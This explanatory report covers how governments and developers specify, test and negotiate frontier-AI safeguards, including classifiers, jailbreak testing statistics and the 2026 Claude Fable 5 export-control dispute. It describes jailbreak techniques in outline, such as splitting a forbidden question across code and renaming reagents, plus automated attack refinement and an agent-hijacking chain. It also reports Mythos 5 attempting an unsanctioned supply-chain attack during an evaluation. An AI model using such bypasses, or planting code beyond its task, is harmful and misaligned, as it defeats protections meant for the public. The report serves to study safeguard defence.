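# Government-specified technical safeguards for frontier AI and how they are negotiated with developers

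## What a technical safeguard is and what a regulator can specify about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and sell access to them. A model that can help programmers find flaws in their own software can also help intruders find those flaws, so developers use technical safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from causing harm or stop people from using it to cause harm. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories still "largely set their own rules" for managing such risks, and he asked Congress for mandatory requirements. Governments have begun to help choose the safeguards, in quite different ways.

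A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A government's legal powers determine whether it may require a developer to run a particular classifier. To tell whether the classifier works, the government would also need to define "works" for a system that can block harmless content or miss dangerous content, and that some users actively try to fool.

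### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore put other software between the user and the model. It cannot enforce this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run it without that software.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse as safeguards for Astra, a model whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as critical. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes much the same combination for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and uses the term "defense in depth", which engineers use for layering imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get through all of them. Both companies also control who gets access to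 which version. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone, but gives Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted partners.

A user of Fable 5 might paste in the code of a small web server and ask where its security holes are. Anthropic uses code scanning as an example of a dual-use request, one that serves a defender and an attacker equally well. The first safeguard restricts access by account, so this user cannot put the question to Mythos 5, as a vetted partner could. A classifier then screens the request. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. This refusal training does not stop every dangerous request on its own. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol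 refused 59%, so about one request in twelve still got past the newer model's training.

Classifiers also check the answer. If one fires at either point, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This would probably happen to the web-server question, because Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities even where the purpose may be defensive. In early data Anthropic released at launch, more than 95% of sessions involved no hand-over. The last step is monitoring, for which Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

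A rule about "the classifier" thus governs only one of several layers, at one stage of a model's life. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while researching a model, on alignment tests and close monitoring while its own staff use it, and on protections against misuse after public release. A classifier on public traffic does nothing to stop a model from breaking out of a test environment before release.

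### How a classifier decides

Anthropic has published how its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work, and says that the classifiers on Fable 5 extend its earlier classifier work. Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but blocking help with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial conversations, labels them harmless or harmful, and trains the classifier on them.

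What comes out is a score. The simplest version is a linear probe, which reuses the numbers that the main model computes internally as it works. If ψ stands for those numbers, the probe calculates

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where W and b are values learned in training and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The score p is an estimate of how likely it is that the conversation is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system acts on anything above it. Training determines the score; the threshold is a decision that somebody has to take.

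The design around the score has changed quickly. Anthropic's first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past the request classifier by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. They got past the answer classifier by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Testers attacking the systems for Anthropic found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half as many per query.

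The exchange classifier took 50% more computing power to run, so the team put a less demanding classifier in front of it. In the first version of this cascade, the first stage passed roughly a tenth of all traffic to the exchange classifier. The first stage can be wrong often because it only escalates, so a false alarm there uses some computing time without users noticing. The final version, which used a probe as the first stage, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find some against the earlier cascade, with much effort and automated tools, and Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust.

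### Two kinds of error and a base rate

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. How much each error matters depends on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones (0.5% of 9,999,900), so only about one alarm in 500 is real, even though both error rates are small. Reviewing each alarm by hand for two minutes would take about 1,670 hours of work per day, which helps explain why developers let the software block or hand over requests automatically.

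Now move the threshold. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 |
| As above | 99 | 50,000 | 1 in about 500 |
| Strict | 100 | 500,000 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| Block everything | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |

Going from the second row to the third catches one more harmful request but blocks 450,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff could be good if the harmful request concerns a pathogen but terrible if it concerns a stolen password, so it can't be judged from the classifier's properties alone.

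Developers make this trade on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and two months later cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, made new training data and retrained the classifier, so that it distinguished harmless from dual-use questions more accurately. A more accurate classifier reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

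A legal standard that fixes only the detection rate is therefore incomplete. A developer could meet a duty to catch 99% of harmful requests by blocking everything, as in the last row of the table, and a nervous developer would tend to overblock. A cap on false positives alone would permit a classifier that never flags anything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper by Sharma and colleagues on the first generation, describes how Anthropic handled this trade-off. The team tried many thresholds and chose the ones that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5% over an unguarded system on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic thus limited the burden on ordinary users first, then maximized protection within that limit. A government worried about attacks might well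 set a minimum detection rate first, then reduce false positives as far as that rate allowed.

Officials would also find wrongful refusals much easier to measure than missed harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% rise in refusals on 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 of them. That count is small, but anybody with access to the traffic could repeat the measurement on a larger sample. Missed requests go undetected, and nobody knows how many of the day's 10 million requests were harmful. A detection rate has to come from test prompts that somebody wrote, so it describes performance against those prompts. Attackers also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers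 can close their accounts, but a 99% detection rate is of little use to an official without a number of attempts attached. Much of the work of British and American testers goes into supplying that number.

### Design, performance and process standards

Regulators of pipelines, cars and factories have long had to decide what to specify. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on hazardous industries, distinguishes rules about means from rules about ends, and rules about one part of a problem from rules about the whole problem. Three of the resulting types of rule matter most here.

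A design standard prescribes which safeguard a firm must use or how to build it, such as a particular type of valve, one of the chapter's examples. An AI version would require every developer to run an exchange classifier on all answers about pathogens. A performance standard sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, as when a building's owner must show that everyone can get out within a given time. For AI, it might require developers to block at least 99% of an agreed set of jailbreaks and no more than 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A process standard requires the firm to study its own risks, choose controls, write them down and check them. The chapter calls this management-based regulation, while some scholars cited in *Management-Based Regulation* call it process-based. California has a law of this type, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and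 report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

An inspector can easily check whether a developer meets a design standard, since the required classifier is either there or not. But design standards can become outdated. A rule based on the best published design in early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for requests and answers, and within a year Anthropic's own testers had shown that this was the weaker design. American policy has long favoured performance standards for related reasons. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, presidential orders since the early 1990s have told federal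 agencies to specify objectives wherever feasible. The feasibility condition matters for AI because a performance standard needs a test that both sides accept and that stays hard after developers have seen it.

Process standards require the least expertise from the regulator, which makes them attractive for a technology that officials understand less well than the firms do. But as the National Academies point out, they do not oblige a firm to adopt any specific technology or reach any specific level of risk. A developer could comply by diligently analysing its risks and documenting its classifier, even if the classifier was weak.

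Few rules are purely design standards or purely performance standards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre on regulation, quotes Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), who treat the two as ends of a spectrum, with the regulator choosing how much discretion to leave the regulated party. A rule can also combine the two, for example by requiring a workplace to use protective equipment that has passed a fire test. A requirement to run a classifier that has passed a specified test would have the same form. Some professionals also call management-based rules "performance-based", so what a rule requires is a better guide to its type than its label.

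### The powers behind a standard

A standard binds nobody until some legal power stands behind it, and governments have several to choose from.

- With a licence, the developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. The authority can attach any kind of standard to its approval.
- An export control restricts which countries or foreign nationals may receive a technology. The US government applied one to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic, which could not check nationality in real time, shut off both models for everyone.
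- An authority may have the power to order a halt or a repair after an evaluation. In a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge. Recommendations that California's governor published in November 2026 would let the state itself order an emergency shutdown, as Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets out.
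- Through procurement, a government sets conditions as a customer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal hazard levels, points to the reviews and independent tests that a new weapon must pass before soldiers use it. Such conditions bind only firms that want the contract.
- An audit duty brings in an outside examiner. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Australia plans to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation.
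- A voluntary agreement rests on a promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is one, and Tam describes the federal approach so far as largely voluntary and led by industry.

The power a government uses does not determine the standard it sets. A licence may require only paperwork, while a power unrelated to software design can still lead a developer to change a design if it badly wants the restriction lifted. An export control, for example, governs who may receive a technology, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier by the time the US government lifted the one on Fable 5.

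## Classifiers that US and UK agencies helped to build and test

Officials were helping Anthropic with its safeguards two years before the US government took Fable 5 offline, and no law required the company to accept the help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, helped Anthropic decide what one classifier should flag. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tested Anthropic's existing classifiers by attacking them.

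### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Blocking every question that mentions uranium would cut off engineering students, doctors and journalists. To block more selectively, Anthropic needed people who know which details would matter to someone building a weapon. Those people mostly work for governments, and much of what they know is secret.

In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (attacking it as an adversary would). According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

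At that stage NNSA was only measuring the risk. After about a year it also gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a security classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier that could check conversations in real time.

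NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, because NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate a larger set of harmful and harmless test cases, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores agreed with the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to their comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

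Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the first figure as a miss rate, with 5.2% of the harmful conversations labelled benign.

The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts it missed. These made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). The 300 prompts therefore included roughly 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

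The accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to performance on real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 27% on this test and nearly 100% on Claude's actual users. The detection rate is more useful. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and the test from NNSA's examples, so 94.8% measures how well the classifier reproduces NNSA's distinctions. That was worth measuring because few others could draw them. But Anthropic describes the test prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, so the detection rate may not hold for attackers, who would try to be unclear.

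Anthropic also ran the classifier as an experimental monitor on a percentage of Claude traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations about the news, because events in the Middle East had people asking about nuclear weapons. A later stage, in which software summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier's record of no false positives therefore did not hold in live traffic, and Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for that traffic. Anthropic did report that the classifier caught test queries from its own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running.

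Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA "if they choose". A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

NNSA described the harm and checked the labels, a narrower role than Anthropic's term "co-developed" might suggest. In Anthropic's account, the agency did not prescribe a type of classifier, and the account gives no minimum detection rate. NNSA supplied the hardest part of a performance standard, a test that an expert authority accepts, but not the pass mark needed to complete it.

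### Government attacks on the constitutional classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, were skilled testers whom Anthropic wanted to break its classifiers, after it had written their constitution and trained them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work started as consultations and grew into continuing access. Each agency tested several successive versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and kept testing after release.

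Anthropic gave the testers much more than a customer would get, including prototypes of safeguards not yet in service and versions of the models with anything from no protection to full protection. The testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model, then refine it as they faced more of the defences. Anthropic also shared descriptions of the safeguards' architecture, lists of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific requests that the classifiers should block. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores. If a change to a failed attack lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.61, for example, they would know that the change had helped, whereas an ordinary attacker would learn only that the attempt had failed.

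Government testers found several kinds of weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic patched some of them, including ones that let hidden instructions in a prompt mislead early versions. Testers also found weaknesses involving disguised harmful requests, so Anthropic improved the classifiers' ability to recognise such content. After testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of exploits, because it decided that patching only that one would leave related ones open. The agencies also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response to that when it published its account in September 2025.

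Anthropic's account does not show how much the classifiers improved. It lists types of weakness but gives neither the number of attempts nor the success rates before and after the changes. UK AISI confirmed the collaboration in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and credited the "in-depth model access" that both Anthropic and OpenAI provided, but it left the details to the companies.

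OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by fixing how it enforced its policies, and to some by retraining parts of its classifiers.

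According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. A real attacker developing the same exploit would probably have been banned before finishing, so the test understates the protection from the whole system. Turning off bans is still the right way to test a classifier, because repeated bans would keep testers from learning much about it.

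CAISI's work with OpenAI shows why testers should look beyond the classifier. CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

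This work depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI its newest model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even while that model was restricted to selected American organisations. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attempt to plant code in software that others use). A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI could not insist on access to Mythos 5.1, whether or not the incident explains Anthropic's decision.

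### How to test a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute discussed its guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards with developers and published it in February 2025 as *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under the guidance, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan justify relying on them.

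The work starts with a definition of the harm and the attacker. UK AISI recommends turning a usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, into a claim about the system, because testers cannot test a prohibition on users. The claim would be that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It should also name the attackers it covers, because stopping a novice requires different defences from stopping a state intelligence service. Anthropic has defined the jailbreaks that worry it most as those that get past the safeguards and produce full, correct answers to most of the questions in a given field.

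Next, the tester and the developer agree on whether the tester will see classifier scores, whether account bans are on, and whether the budget is ten hours or a thousand. These terms can change the result as much as the quality of the safeguard does, so a result reported without them is hard to interpret. They also determine which part of the system is tested. UK AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output from those that keep dangerous people off the system, and a test with bans switched off covers only the first kind.

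Testers then carry out the attack by writing prompts by hand, using software to generate and refine them, or doing both. UK AISI also counts static evaluations, which are tests on an existing set of prompts, as evidence. The refusal rate that OpenAI gives for Astra seems to be this kind of evidence. Static tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing two models, but they only cover attacks that somebody has already thought of, while a red-teamer can change approach after a failure.

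Someone then has to grade the outputs, because a model may appear to comply with a request about a pathogen but give a wrong or useless answer. UK AISI therefore compares the answers with those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and counts a universal jailbreak as strong if their accuracy is close. This is one reason testers ask for the unprotected version of a model. The comparison does not measure how dangerous a jailbreak is, since a novice may be unable to use even an accurate answer.

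The test also needs harmless requests, preferably borderline ones, because otherwise a classifier that blocks everything would get a perfect score. None of UK AISI's five steps is specifically to count blocked harmless requests, and the developer is better placed to do this because it holds the traffic. The nuclear test did include harmless prompts, but only about 80. For GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI asked outside advisers where its cyber safeguards could hinder legitimate defenders. They recommended keeping many kinds of authorised vulnerability research available to everyone and reserving some advanced defensive work for verified users.

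After a fix, the testers should attack again, since a patch may fail or create a new vulnerability. This step is easily skipped in the rush before a launch. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI made several updates in response. But the version it then gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers. This is some reassurance, but those testers had not found the universal jailbreak.

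Safeguard tests usually produce a number of hours or a list of weaknesses, and an official needs to know whether that result is good enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a May 2025 paper by the UK AI Security Institute with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, proposes a way to judge this. The developer estimates how much effort each layer of its safeguards adds for an attacker and combines the estimates. It then feeds the total into an "uplift model", which estimates how far such obstacles deter misuse in the real world, using separate evidence about what the AI can do and who might want to misuse it.

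As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to get help with a weapon from a chatbot. If getting past the safeguards takes ten minutes, perhaps 500 of them succeed. If it takes a full day of expert work and gets several accounts banned, perhaps 5 do. The developer multiplies each figure by the chance that the help leads to an attack, then compares the result with a limit it set in advance. It repeats the estimate after release, as new jailbreaks appear and more people look for them.

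The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate because nobody has good data on how many people would try or how soon they would give up. Even so, the method requires a developer to write down its guesses, which an official can then dispute. It also explains why UK AISI measures effort.

### Hours of expert work to a universal jailbreak

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but finding them had come to take more work. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

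| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in UK AISI's comparison | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, before its June 2026 launch | Not limited to one domain | None found in thousands of hours |

UK AISI measured the first three times in the table, although the GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's account. The last row is based on Anthropic's statement, reported by Quartz (2026), that the US government, UK AISI and other outside organisations had all failed to find a universal jailbreak.

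The UK government cited the fortyfold increase as evidence that developers were making "huge strides". That seems fair for the best-defended systems, but the figure compares just two systems in one domain, biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other domains, and basic, widely available techniques still worked on some recent systems. The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which systems it applies them to. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably safer.

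Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models. A user can run the model without a classifier and cheaply remove its refusal training, and the developer cannot recall the copies to patch them. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the October 2026 summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further.

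Expert hours are a better measure than a refusal rate for most purposes, since they measure how much work an attacker must do. But they are hard to compare across tests because they depend on the tester's access, experience and tools. Seven hours for a tester who can see the classifier's scores might correspond to several weeks for one who can't. A tester who has worked for months on one company's safeguards will also break the next version faster than a newcomer would, which makes progress look smaller than it is. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation can reduce the human hours even when the classifier is unchanged, and a regulator who had written "at least 20 expert hours" into a rule would have to decide whether to count the computer's hours.

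### What a clean test can prove

Fable 5's row in the table raises a statistical question. When testers try hard and find nothing, how safe is the system?

Take the simplest case, in which a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. Assume that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5% and solve:

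(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, giving 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

The same calculation applies to false positives. The nuclear classifier raised no false alarms on about 80 harmless prompts, which gives an upper bound of roughly 3.6% on its false-positive rate. The test result is therefore consistent with as many as about 360 false alarms a day on a service that handles 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics daily.

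A bound of 1% also offers little protection against repeated attempts. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A test of 300 attempts without a success therefore cannot rule out that an equally persistent attacker would almost certainly get through. To show with the same statistical confidence that this attacker's overall chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 17,500 attempts without a success, or 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

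That is the favourable case, because it assumes that attempts are independent, whereas attackers learn from their failures. As an invented example, suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the next. The probability of success within 50 attempts is then about 73%, compared with 5% if the chance had stayed at 0.1%. The automated systems that CAISI and UK AISI built work in this way, starting from a weak jailbreak and improving it step by step.

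Universal jailbreaks fit the assumption even worse. Nearly every attempt fails until an attacker finds one, and then nearly every attempt works for that attacker and anyone who gets a copy. No single success rate describes both periods. In UK AISI's comparison, the expert needed over 7 hours to break the later system, so a 6-hour test would have found no way to break it.

The developer has some advantages. Failed attempts on a live system raise flags, and the developer can ban the account or patch the weakness before the attacker learns enough to succeed. Few attackers have a government tester's skill or access. These advantages are hard to quantify, and they do not help once somebody has published a working jailbreak that the developer has not noticed.

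Anthropic's testing of Fable 5 was much larger than 300 attempts. ITPro quotes the company as saying that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The same reasoning would put the upper bound at 3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 330 hours, if discoveries came at a constant rate per hour of effort, which they probably do not. A hundred people who each try for ten hours may all give up at the same early obstacle, while one team that works for 1,000 hours gets past it. And once a model is on public sale, attackers can together put in another 1,000 hours very quickly. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 after this testing, and the US government's order took it offline within days.

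## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and the talks that lifted it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night no customer could use either model, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July. Anthropic trained a new classifier in the interim while its executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The episode is probably the clearest American case of a developer changing a specific safeguard under government pressure.

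The public record is more detailed on Anthropic's side than on the government's. Lutnick set out the government's position in three letters to Anthropic, which became public through the press, and officials said little on the record about the technical problem. Anthropic published two long, detailed accounts, but it wanted its product back on sale.

### From launch to shutdown

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, set off the dispute. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report on the method, according to an Axios story summarised in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government referred only to a "trusted partner",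 which CNN identified as Amazon.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, less than a day after the call. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AInauten's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, another summary of Axios' reporting, adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning and that users had lost access by about 10 pm.

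The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the wording. Because Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, it also cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not told it to do.

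Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved the problem either. Many companies had built Fable 5 into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these companies might also have to control access. A Texan firm with one Canadian programmer could have broken the rule through an internal coding tool that automatically sent requests to Fable 5.

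### What the bypass could do

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company reported the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

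Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's own comparison, then, the bypass gave an attacker no capability on these tasks beyond what other available tools already allowed.

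The government's side described the bypass as much more serious. Gold reports its claim that the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos.

Anthropic's comparison does not fully settle this, because it covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported. A better test would use the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 solves 60 of 100 hard hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 20. Anthropic would be right if Fable 5 with the bypass solved about 20, and Sacks would be right if it solved 55. Anthropic's account does not describe such a test, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence.

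Outside security researchers mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought the bypass was easy to use but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers (Fortune, 2026). The ease of the bypass gives some support to the officials, since many people will find an easy bypass. But the bypass matters much less if those people could get the same help from Haiku 4.5.

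On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later more than 100. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media reports that they argued the bypass allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent" process for assessing AI risks, according to SecurityWeek.

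The signatories have relevant expertise, and many of them regularly use competing models, so they could compare the model with others. They also defend networks for a living, so losing the model affected them directly, and they may have given less weight to a risk that would fall on others. Their claim about code review is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that the model wrote an exploit once, although defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

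### Whether Anthropic had refused to act

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. According to Sacks, the administration asked the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after it refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

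Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June, and said the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be accurate if officials described the problem by phone, demanded action, and were told it was minor. If Anthropic had only the 90 minutes Axios reported, it could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier, so "fix it or pull it" would have meant pulling it. If the request came earlier in the day, the company had more time to offer a temporary measure, such as a stricter threshold.

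A week later, President Trump told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded "very quickly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He was talking about the company's response after the order, so his remark does not directly contradict the officials' complaint about what happened before it.

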